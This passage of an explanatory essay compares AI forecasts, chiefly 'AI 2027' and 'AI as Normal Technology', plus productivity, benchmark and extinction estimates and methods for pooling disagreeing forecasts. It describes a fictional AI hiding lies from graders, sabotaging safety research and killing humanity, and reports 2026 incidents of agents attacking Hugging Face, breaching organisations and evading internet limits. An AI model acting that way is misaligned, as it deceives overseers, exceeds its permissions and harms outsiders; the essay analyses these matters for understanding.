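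The scenario does include bottlenecks. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best programmers working at 30 times human speed, yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. Faster algorithmic improvement also doesn't speed up the growth in computing power, which provides about half of AI progress and continues at its usual rate. Even if algorithms improve 10 times as fast, overall progress is therefore only about five times as fast.

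The scenario also depends on nobody being able to check what the systems are trying to do. OpenBrain writes down goals and rules for its AI, but training rewards whatever looks good to the human or AI graders, so a system that hides its lies well can get the same grades as an honest one. Agent-4, the September system, ends up with the goals of succeeding at research and gaining influence, and it treats its makers' rules as an annoyance.

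The last part of AI 2027's argument is the race between governments. In the scenario, China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027 and stays close behind. When safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, a committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to stop using it and risk losing the lead. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to it, the successor wins the trust of politicians and generals, and in 2030 AI kills humanity with biological weapons because people are in its way. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 off and switches to a weaker system whose reasoning people can read, and humans keep control.

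The title causes some confusion because, when the scenario came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI but thought a later date more likely than not. Lifland said on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail, and that detail makes any story less likely to come true. Getting the month of an event or the details of a theft wrong therefore doesn't refute them. It is fairer to judge whether each step in the scenario would lead to the next, and how fast events are moving through those steps.

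### The slow stages in AI as Normal Technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide AI's path from the laboratory to the wider economy into four stages. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage and a way to measure it.

| Stage | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Benchmarks |
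| Innovation, or making products | An AI code editor | Studies of people working with and without the product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys of use |
| Adaptation by organisations and the law | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics |

Every stage has its own speed limit. Individual habits change slowly but fairly predictably, while institutions may hardly change at all. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of keeping it. More capable AI doesn't remove such limits, because they lie outside the AI system.

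Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict slow effects even if AI improves quickly. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, some of them came to favor the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that one weak product was no reason to agree with them, and they add that a sudden breakthrough would be no reason to disagree. Their position is consistent, but it means that news about capabilities, which is most AI news, provides little evidence for or against their account.

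Kapoor and Narayanan's case on safety is separate from their case on jobs, so a reader can accept their view of jobs without accepting their view of safety. They think people can control AI systems without first giving them the right goals, by limiting and monitoring what the systems do, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Deliberate misuse is harder to deal with. Their argument about jobs rests on slow diffusion, as they explain in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, but an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company first, as they note in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. Against misuse, they therefore rely on strengthening defences throughout society.

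### Where the two accounts part

In both accounts, AI does a growing share of AI research, but they differ on what happens once it can do nearly all of it. According to *Lab vs. Life*, a blog post about the two essays, superintelligence in *AI 2027* comes out of a fairly isolated laboratory, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think progress depends on a back-and-forth between research and everyday use.

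"AI as Normal Technology" argues that an AI system becomes reliable at a job only after people have used it for that job, found its mistakes and fixed them. How quickly this can happen is limited by how willing hospitals, banks and courts are to try the system. Kokotajlo and colleagues think that automated researchers would find ways for AI to learn from far less experience. Such a system could start work at a firm the way a capable new employee does, and the firm would have to change very little to use it.

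People can learn new jobs in weeks, so rapid learning is possible in principle. But they draw on decades of experience of the world, and nobody has shown that a laboratory can replace that experience with simulations and data from the internet. Most of the other disputes depend on whether AI could learn jobs this quickly. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, disputes six claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits and that control without alignment is enough. All three would be much harder to defend if AI could learn any job quickly by itself.

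### One test score, two readings

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5 percent. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent in one with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed.

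Someone who accepts *AI 2027* will see rising benchmark scores as evidence that AI is rapidly getting better at unfamiliar tasks, which automated research requires. Narayanan and Kapoor's account implies progress only at the invention stage. They argue that benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning that they don't measure what people think they measure. For example, a system can fix isolated software bugs better than any programmer and still be unable to do a programmer's job.

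An observation favours one account over another only if it was more likely under that account. Both sides had said in advance that AI might soon beat the best people on ARC-AGI-3. If one side had given a high score by now a 90 percent chance and the other had given it 80 percent, someone who began undecided should raise their confidence in the first side only from 50 to 53 percent after seeing that score.

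### The joint statement

In November 2025, authors from both sides published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which lists eleven points of agreement. They trace the list to a workshop that July, where several of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

Most of the agreement depends on the idea of strong AGI, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Until it exists, both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology. When AI automates one task, people will move to another, and some other step will hold up research. Both sides also think:

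- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.
- At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website.
- Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
- AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
- Governments should watch for rapid improvement that a company keeps secret.

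The *AI 2027* team agreed to the first point only narrowly. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was then 2030, Thomas Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Each date was two to four years later than the forecaster's median when the scenario was published.

Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which already looks doubtful. OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026 contain hundreds of claimed mathematical results, and if even a fraction of them hold up, AI reached this ability in at least one field more than two years before then. This doesn't help to choose between the two sides, since they shared the expectation, but it suggests that both underestimated how quickly AI would advance.

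They also agreed that Narayanan and Kapoor's account will have failed if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within about ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are also more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. The statement has no equivalent test for *AI 2027*, whose authors think strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within the decade. If it hasn't arrived by 2035, that would still count against them.

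Evidence that arrives in 2035 won't help much with decisions made now. Both sides said they were working on measures that could distinguish the two futures sooner, but they didn't include any. According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said he would change his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special set-up in 2025 or 2026.

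### The scenario's pace so far

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has graded its own predictions and found that events were moving about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the superhuman programmer predicted for March 2027 would arrive in early 2028.

That date is probably too early, because the group's estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research was only 17 percent of what it had predicted. All the later acceleration in the scenario depends on this speed-up. There are signs that it has grown since. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, compared with under 1 percent in February, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. But Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and the share of work Claude leads doesn't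 measure how much faster the research goes, because the steps left to people may be the slowest.

The best outside measurements come from METR, which gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, the estimate was at least 16 hours.

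Kokotajlo and colleagues started from METR's earlier finding that the horizon had been doubling every four months since 2024. They assumed that the doubling would get faster, so that by March 2027 AI could succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take a person years. More recent estimates of the doubling time are between three and four and a half months, so the trend they started from has held up well.

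The further acceleration is much less certain. If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it will reach 128 hours, or about three working weeks, in March 2027. It would reach a working year of 2,000 hours only in mid-2028, and even then the AI would complete tasks of that length only half the time. The true starting figure may be higher, since 16 hours is a minimum and METR has too few long tasks to measure anything above it reliably. METR's measurements have therefore become uninformative just as the predictions of the two accounts begin to differ.

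In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that there is "mounting evidence" of agents working alone for very long periods on certain kinds of task. They were commenting on Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system for $917. But they pointed out that Google's supposedly single prompt was thousands of lines long, and that nobody outside the company could check whether the agents had copied existing code.

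### Adoption and revenue

Narayanan and Kapoor make their clearest predictions about adoption. In their essay, they cited a 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, according to the critique *AI is Not Normal Technology*. Use has since grown at a moderate pace. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

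Large companies are adopting AI faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms that reported any effect on profits stayed at 37 percent. One would expect this if organisations have to change before they benefit, and it is the best evidence so far for the view that AI spreads in slow stages.

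Revenue fits *AI 2027* better. In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026. By August OpenAI's sales were running at over $40 billion a year, according to The Business Times, and a source told Reuters that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. These figures project recent sales over a full year, so they overstate what a fast-growing company earns in the calendar year. Even so, AI revenue is growing at least as fast as the scenario assumed. The revenue and adoption figures can both be right, because a few heavy users, such as software companies, could account for much of the spending while most firms hardly change.

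Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that evolution never selected humans for either ability, so there is no reason to think humans are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that people forecast with tools and training, and that much of the remaining error in forecasts comes from events nobody could foresee.

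Recent evidence casts some doubt on the prediction about persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-argued champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The experiment doesn't quite test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interest, because many donors are glad to have given even though it costs them money. But the result makes it harder to believe that trained people are already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be.

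### The incidents of 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was one of several such incidents. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during wrongly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had got around limits on its internet access, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

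The incidents support *AI 2027* on one important point. *AI 2027* predicted that training would produce systems that pursue success at their tasks and treat rules as obstacles, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack behaved that way. But the scenario's fictional AI, Agent-4, also hides a long-term plan to gain power, and no real system is known to have done that.

Narayanan and Kapoor can say that ordinary institutions worked, since the companies investigated, published what they found and stopped some training. But the incidents count against two of their claims. They wrote that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, yet these systems reached outsiders during development. They might answer that running an agent with internet access is already deployment, but then companies deploy AI long before any customer or regulator sees it. They also suggested that AI is easy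 to control, but if it were, two of the leading companies would probably not have repeatedly failed to control their systems within a few months.

The evidence on whether governments are racing to develop AI is mixed. Axios reported that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. That is more cooperation than *AI 2027* describes at this stage. In the same week, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

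### Positions beyond these two

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic than *AI 2027*. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train AI systems rather than design them, so they can't choose the systems' goals. Evolution selected our ancestors for having children, yet humans invented contraception. They argue that a superintelligence would likewise end up with goals that only loosely match its training, and would use the world's resources to pursue them, leaving nothing for us. They call for a worldwide halt to the development of such systems.

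Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with *AI 2027* mainly about its hopeful ending, in which a few hundred researchers make the next system safe within months. They think people would get only one try with a system able to overpower them, and that no field of engineering gets something so difficult right the first time. Their argument is strongest if AI abilities jump suddenly. If abilities grow gradually, failures like those of 2026 give developers some practice, although lessons from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones.

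Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, rejects a premise that Yudkowsky, Soares and Kokotajlo share. He calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He thinks predicting text doesn't give a system a young child's understanding of the physical world or the ability to plan in it. He expects machines to reach human level eventually, but by other methods.

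LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor are all known as sceptics, but recent progress affects their arguments differently. LeCun's argument is about what language models can learn, so each new ability they show in mathematics or research weakens it somewhat. He could still be right about physical work, where progress has been slower. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy does not depend on LeCun being right.

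In September 2026 more than 20 researchers published a paper on how fast AI might advance. They included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio (another founder of modern AI), Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, they wrote that some extrapolations, which they described as tentative, suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

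The date is about what METR's figures imply. If task length doubled every four months from 16 hours, it would reach 1,000 hours, or six months of work, in March 2028. Both dates are uncertain because they assume the trend will continue well past the point where METR can measure it. The date is a year later than the one *AI 2027* gives for a superhuman programmer. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it without changing their economic forecast, because automating a research project is still only the first of their four stages.

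## What expert disagreement is evidence of

Two forecasters can disagree without either misjudging the evidence, because they may be answering different questions. The table compares the main disagreements and what has happened since.

| Outcome | Horizon | Forecasters | Size of the gap | Main source of the gap | Observed since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in TFP | Ten years | Acemoglu; Aghion and Bunel | 0.66% and 6.8% | How many tasks AI can do, and how many firms will pay for it | No clear effect of AI in US productivity statistics |
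| Yearly growth | About 2035 | GATE; Jones and Tonetti, if the past pattern continues | 30% and 2 to 2.5% | When machines will be able to do the last tasks | 17 times as much code, but only 1.3 times as many software releases |
| Unemployment | 2030 | Amodei; surveyed economists | 10 to 20%, and 6% if AI progress is rapid | How fast firms replace people, and how soon those people find work | 4.2% in June 2026, with less hiring of young people in exposed jobs |
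| Pace of research | 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" | Amodei; Kapoor and Narayanan | Ten times faster, and possibly slower | Whether experiments, trials and checking can speed up too | Many new proofs in mathematics, no sign of shorter drug trials |
| Strong AGI | About 2035 | *AI 2027*; Narayanan and Kapoor | More likely than not, and unlikely | Whether AI can learn a job without years of use in it | Events at about 65% of the scenario's pace |
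| Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 3% and 0.38% | Starting assumptions, and how well society would respond | Faster AI progress than either group expected |

### Where the gaps come from

To find out why two forecasts differ, one can first restate them so that they cover the same event, unit and date. If they still differ, each forecaster can say what would follow if AI reached a particular level of ability. If this removes the difference, the forecasters disagreed about AI's capability. Otherwise, they disagree about its effects or began with different assumptions.

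Some gaps shrink when both sides answer the same question. The median researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey gave a 10 percent chance of extinction or a permanent loss of human power. That is 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction, but it also includes futures in which people survive without power.

The productivity forecasts differ because they make different assumptions about AI's capability and adoption. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes three futures. Multiplying roughly the same four quantities as in Acemoglu's formula gives results close to the paper's. The table shows the inputs for each future, taken from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, with the cost savings converted to percentages.

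| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of cases in which firms use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost each time | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain over six years, to 2030 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |

Changing only the adoption figure from modest to extreme would triple the gain, while changing the two figures for what AI can do would multiply it by nearly seven. One team produced all three scenarios, so a range this wide can come from uncertainty alone. The team includes Korinek, whose main AGI scenario has the economy growing by 18 percent a year, and Jones, who expects weak links to hold growth back for decades. Evidently, people with such different expectations can share a model and argue about its inputs.

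Other disagreements remain even when everyone assumes the same AI progress. Karger and colleagues found that economists disagree more about growth within each scenario than about which scenario will happen. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters', and still six times theirs when both groups assumed AGI by 2070.

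Starting assumptions matter most where there is little direct evidence. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a worried forecaster puts it at 20 percent. Both then see an incident that is five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. The incident multiplies both forecasters' odds by five, so the sceptic moves to 0.5 percent and the worried forecaster to 56 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 55. This is one reason new incidents may not bring the two camps together.

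### Acemoglu and the line from optimist to pessimist

Forecasters can sometimes be ranked by how much they expect AI to change a single outcome, but their ranking on one outcome is a poor guide to their ranking on another. On jobs, for example, Tawil sorts opinions into three loose groups in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. These include the "alarmed", who think AI will replace much white-collar labour in roughly a decade, and the "patient", who expect gradual change.

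Acemoglu has one of the lowest productivity forecasts and a worst case in which unemployment triples. The two are consistent if AI replaces many workers but is only slightly cheaper than they are. If firms hand AI tasks that make up 15 percent of the economy's costs and save 4 percent on each, productivity rises by 0.15 × 0.04, or 0.6 percent, even though people have lost a large amount of work. Acemoglu told Fortune that even widespread automation adds little if the machines are barely better than the workers or cost a lot to install (Lichtenberg, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, 2026). He added that really large gains would need something close to AGI.

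Acemoglu also takes the technology seriously. He says people must have their heads in the sand to call current AI a "stochastic parrot", a program that strings together plausible words without understanding (Lichtenberg, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same*, 2026). He praises its mathematical proofs but thinks it still needs a lot of supervision. Acemoglu (2023) told the US Senate that he didn't believe AGI was feasible within the next several decades. In October 2026 he said he didn't know what AI would be capable of in 15 years (NDTV Profit, *AI Could Triple Unemployment In Next Decade, Warns Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu*).

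He sounds as worried about AI's dangers as many safety researchers. In an article that MIT News quotes, he calls AI "one of the gravest threats that humanity has ever faced", mainly because it could weaken people's ability to learn, experiment and share knowledge. He worries less about machines ruling over people. He also warns of what he calls distorted intelligence, in which systems trained to hit a target reach it in ways nobody authorised, as OpenAI's agents may have done when they attacked Hugging Face.

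The economist Joshua Gans replies that this is the traditional worry of AI safety research, and that a system can be both distorted and superintelligent. Acemoglu expects AI to add little output, yet according to Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, he wants to confine it to safe uses and treat it more like a man-made germ than an everyday tool.

Scott Alexander has expressed the opposite combination of views. He takes extinction seriously enough to have co-written *AI 2027*, but in an earlier Astral Codex Ten essay, *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, he doubted that AI was causing unemployment at the time. He relied partly on a study Acemoglu had co-written, which found that workplaces exposed to AI hired fewer people for non-AI jobs but found no effect on employment across whole occupations or industries.

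### Disagreement between peers

Philosophers ask what a person should believe after learning that an epistemic peer, someone equally well placed to judge, disagrees. Kelly (2006) uses the term for people who are equally intelligent, honest and thorough and have seen the same evidence and arguments. Matheson, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, adds that peers on a question are equally likely to be right about it.

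In an example from David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Each should become much less sure of their own answer, because they are equally likely to have made a mistake.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the general principle that you should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as your own, which he calls the equal weight view. He argues that denying it leads to an absurd result. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of close horse races and often disagree about the winner. If you could favour your own judgement each time simply because it is yours, you would conclude that your friend had made most of the mistakes and that you were the better judge, without anyone having checked the results.

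In *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, Thomas Kelly (2010) replies that the equal weight view ignores what the original evidence supports. Suppose the evidence justifies 30 percent confidence in some claim, but two people misread it and arrive at 70 and 90. If they average their estimates, their new confidence of 80 percent is reasonable on the equal weight view, even though neither had a good reason for their original belief. Under Kelly's alternative, the Total Evidence View, a peer's opinion is part of the evidence, but the original evidence still counts, so whoever judged it correctly has less reason to move than whoever misjudged it.

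Another difficulty for the equal weight view is that anyone who believes it and counts its doubters as peers must become less confident of it, as Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* holds that something close to it must still be right, but according to *More hope for conciliationism*, views of this kind have had a largely negative reception.

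Kelly is right that combining two bad readings of the evidence doesn't produce a good one. But his principle is hard to follow, since each side will think it judged correctly. It is more useful when readers can inspect the evidence. Anyone can see that Acemoglu's 23 percent figure for profitable tasks comes from a study of computer vision at current costs, and can ask whether it should hold for ten years, so they don't need to take the midpoint between 0.66 and 6.8 percent. A reader who can't assess the arguments about extinction has little to go on besides other people's opinions, and will find it hard to avoid giving them roughly equal weight.

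On Elga's view, you decide whether somebody is a peer by asking how likely you would have thought them to be right, setting aside the disputed question and your reasoning about it. On a subject such as abortion, two people may disagree about so many related questions that neither would have counted the other as a peer. The sceptics and the worried experts in Rosenberg and colleagues' project were in much the same position. They disagreed about how fast the world changes, how well society would respond and how far to trust long arguments. So even the equal weight view doesn't clearly require them to average their forecasts.

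### Whether these forecasters are peers

Economists, AI researchers and superforecasters aren't peers by Kelly's definition, because they haven't studied the same evidence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that the AI researchers it surveyed have no known skill at forecasting in general. They are among the people best placed to make educated guesses about the technology, but that expertise doesn't make them good judges of, for example, how hospitals buy software.

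Asking who is likely to be right makes more sense for each part of a forecast than for the forecast as a whole. The experts in the 2022 tournament predicted AI's abilities more accurately than the superforecasters did. Economists know the most about adoption, although nobody has published a comparison of their accuracy on AI adoption with that of the other groups. No group has a record that could show it forecasts extinction better than another.

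Skilled forecasters also disagree among themselves. A comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* compares the tournament's superforecasters with Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and much higher estimates of AI risk. The commenter guesses that Samotsvety's members have thought about the subject for longer and know more about the technology, but warns that the two groups' forecasts are hard to compare directly. Even so, the difference suggests that people who are good at short-range forecasting can reach different conclusions about AI risk.

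The number of people who hold an opinion matters less when they share sources. Acemoglu's forecast and the Stanford payroll study both use Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings. *AI 2027* and several later forecasts extrapolate METR's time horizons. An error in either source would affect all the work that uses it.

Statisticians have a formula for how much this reduces the value of a crowd. If n people's errors have an average correlation of ρ with one another, their average is as accurate as that of

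n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.2, ten forecasters are worth 3.6 independent ones and a hundred are worth 4.8. The 1,580 researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey would be worth 5.0. The true correlation for AI forecasts is unknown, but it is unlikely to be near zero, because experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI on all four of the tests in the tournament.

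### Pooling two forecasts

People who split the difference between forecasts still have to choose how. If one forecaster gives an AI catastrophe a 20 percent chance and another gives it 0.1 percent, their average is (20 + 0.1)/2, or about 10 percent.

The other common method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Here the odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.001/0.999 = 0.001. Their geometric mean is the square root of their product, √(0.25 × 0.001), or 0.0158. Converting back to a probability gives 0.0158/1.0158, or about 1.6 percent. Taking the median would give the same result as averaging the two probabilities, because the median of two numbers is their average.

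| The two forecasts | Average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0.1% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 40% and 0.1% | 20% | 2.5% |
| 20% and 0.0001% | 10% | 0.05% |

The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the higher forecast, while the geometric mean is very sensitive to the lower one. A person who writes 0.0001 percent instead of 0.1 percent can greatly reduce the geometric mean. This is a serious weakness for extinction forecasts, because people are bad at telling such tiny probabilities apart.

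Averaging two forecasters' probabilities is correct if one of them is right, the other is wrong, and you have no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for this with the example of an onlooker who hears 10 percent from one expert and 1 percent from another. If an engineer gives a bridge a 20 percent chance of collapsing today and a colleague says one in a trillion, the geometric mean is about one in two million, while the average is about 10 percent. Few people would drive across, which fits the average better than the geometric mean.

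The geometric mean suits forecasters who have read the same evidence with random errors, where an error is as likely to double the odds as to halve them. It also gives the same result whether one pools before or after new evidence arrives, while the average does so only if the forecasters' weights are updated too. Suppose both forecasters learn something that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten. The geometric mean is then 14 percent in either order. The average is 53 percent if one pools first, but 36 percent if one pools afterwards with equal weights. The news surprised the sceptic more, so the worried forecaster should then get more weight, which brings the second figure up to 53 percent as well.

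If forecasters have independent evidence, both methods are too cautious. If two doctors each start from even odds and reach 80 percent after running separate tests, each test has raised the odds fourfold. Together, the tests raise the odds to 16 to 1, so the doctors should be 94 percent confident. If both had read the same test result, 80 percent would be right. Researchers therefore often move pooled forecasts further from the starting point, or base rate, but experts also disagree about the base rate for extinction.

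Studies of accuracy mostly favour the median or odds-based methods for combining forecasts. *Aggregating forecasts* cites Satopää and colleagues, who tested an odds-based formula on forecasts of 69 political events by over 1,300 people and found that it beat several common methods. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compares medians with averages on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions where lower scores are better. Among superforecasters, the difference was trivial, with the median scoring 0.1110 and the average 0.1123. Among the public, the median did clearly better, scoring 0.1450 against 0.1586, probably because wild guesses affect it less.

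Pooling forecasts has limits even on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that the median forecast in the 2022 tournament was more accurate than extending the current trend.

None of this research can show whether 10 or 1.6 percent is more accurate, because that would take dozens of comparable events and extinction can happen only once. Averaging is probably the better fit for the dispute between sceptics and worried experts, because the two camps have different pictures of the future and at most one of them can be right. The weights needn't be equal. Someone who gives the worried forecaster's picture a 10 percent chance of being right gets 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 2 percent.

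### "Nobody knows" and "everyone agrees"

The wide range of forecasts about AI means that many forecasters must be wrong, and it should lower the confidence of anyone who can't tell which. But some forecasters may still know more than others, as the experts did about AI's progress in mathematics. Forecasters who disagree about one date may also agree about another. Both groups in the tournament put the probability of extinction by 2030 at 0.02 percent or less. People who conclude from the disagreement that nobody knows anything about AI's future often plan for a future much like the present, which is itself a forecast.

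Agreement among experts can be just as misleading. Before METR's trial of AI coding tools in early 2025, economists and AI experts forecast nearly the same time savings, but developers in the trial took longer with the tools.

Groups can also give similar median forecasts even when their members are very uncertain. The groups that Karger and colleagues surveyed gave nearly the same median growth forecast for 2030, but most of the variance in economists' forecasts came from each economist's own uncertainty.

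### Selection and financial interest

Few people who think astrology is nonsense spend years studying it, so a survey of astrologers would find strong support for astrology. People's existing beliefs also affect whether they enter other fields, though less strongly. Suppose 10 percent of students fear AI, and those students are 20 times as likely as the rest to become safety researchers. Then 69 percent of safety researchers will have feared AI before they read any of the research. AI companies likewise attract people who already expect great things from the technology.

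*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that respondents who had thought more about AI's risks tended to give higher probabilities of disaster. Selection may explain part of this, since people who already worry about AI may be more likely to think about its risks. Such selection is a good reason not to judge a view by how many experts in a field hold it, but it has no bearing on whether their arguments are sound.

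Financial incentives favor different claims about AI. AI companies gain from bold forecasts. Employers may prefer to blame AI for layoffs that have other causes. CBS News' *Artificial intelligence and the future of work* reports that US companies have cited AI more than any other reason for layoffs this year. Critics have interests as well. Acemoglu had a new book out when he gave some of his 2026 interviews, and Gans admits to bias because strict limits on AI would probably rule out a start-up he is involved with.

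One donor has also funded much of the research on catastrophe and growth. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, employed Carlsmith, published Davidson's report on explosive growth and paid for Rosenberg and colleagues' project. It also funded the survey by Karger and colleagues, in which economists forecast almost unchanged growth. So although the donor worries about AI, it has paid for results that give little support to dramatic forecasts. It may still influence which questions researchers ask.

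A speaker's interest in a claim is a reason to discount it, and the right discount depends on how likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were false. Suppose a company leader has a 95 percent chance of predicting an AI revolution if one is coming and an 80 percent chance if not. The prediction should raise an undecided listener's estimate that one is coming only from 50 to 54 percent. A claim that goes against the speaker's interest deserves more weight. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's head of economics contradicted his chief executive by finding no significant effect of AI on the labour market. But that finding also reassures politicians who might otherwise restrict the company, so it isn't wholly against Anthropic's interest.

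Companies with a stake in AI shouldn't be ignored altogether, because they have evidence that nobody else has, including records of how people use AI and how much it speeds up research. A company's measurements deserve more attention than its leaders' predictions because outsiders can check them, especially if the company releases enough data for others to repeat the analysis.

### Track records on questions without feedback

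The psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of Karger's co-authors, did much of the research that made people doubt expert forecasts. For a book published in 2005, he collected forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts over roughly two decades. On average they did little better than simple rules such as predicting no change, and their accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. His later tournaments identified superforecasters, who did much better, but mostly on questions that resolved within about a year.

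People in those tournaments could see how their forecasts turned out and correct their habits. Nobody gets that feedback on extinction or on growth in 2050. Some of those habits probably still help, such as starting from base rates and avoiding overconfidence. But a forecaster also has to choose the right base rate, and practice on elections and wars gives little guidance about whether AI resembles electricity or a new species. In the 2022 tournament, there was no link between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk, which is consistent with this, although 38 questions are too few to rule out a weak link.

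Tetlock's findings therefore favour neither superforecasters nor AI researchers on such questions. The closest evidence comes from a later study in which he and his colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which national borders would change. So knowledge of a subject can help over decades, at least where change is slow and depends on things that specialists understand. The forecasters disagree, among other things, about whether AI is such a subject.

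## Deciding when forecasts conflict

Governments often have to choose a policy before anyone knows which forecasters are right. This matters less when the competing forecasts lead to the same choice. As a simple rule, a measure that would prevent a loss is worth taking if

probability of the loss > cost of acting ÷ loss avoided

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. One forecaster gives it a 0.1 percent chance and another gives it 10 percent. The table shows what each forecaster would decide about three measures, assuming that any one of the measures would certainly prevent the catastrophe.

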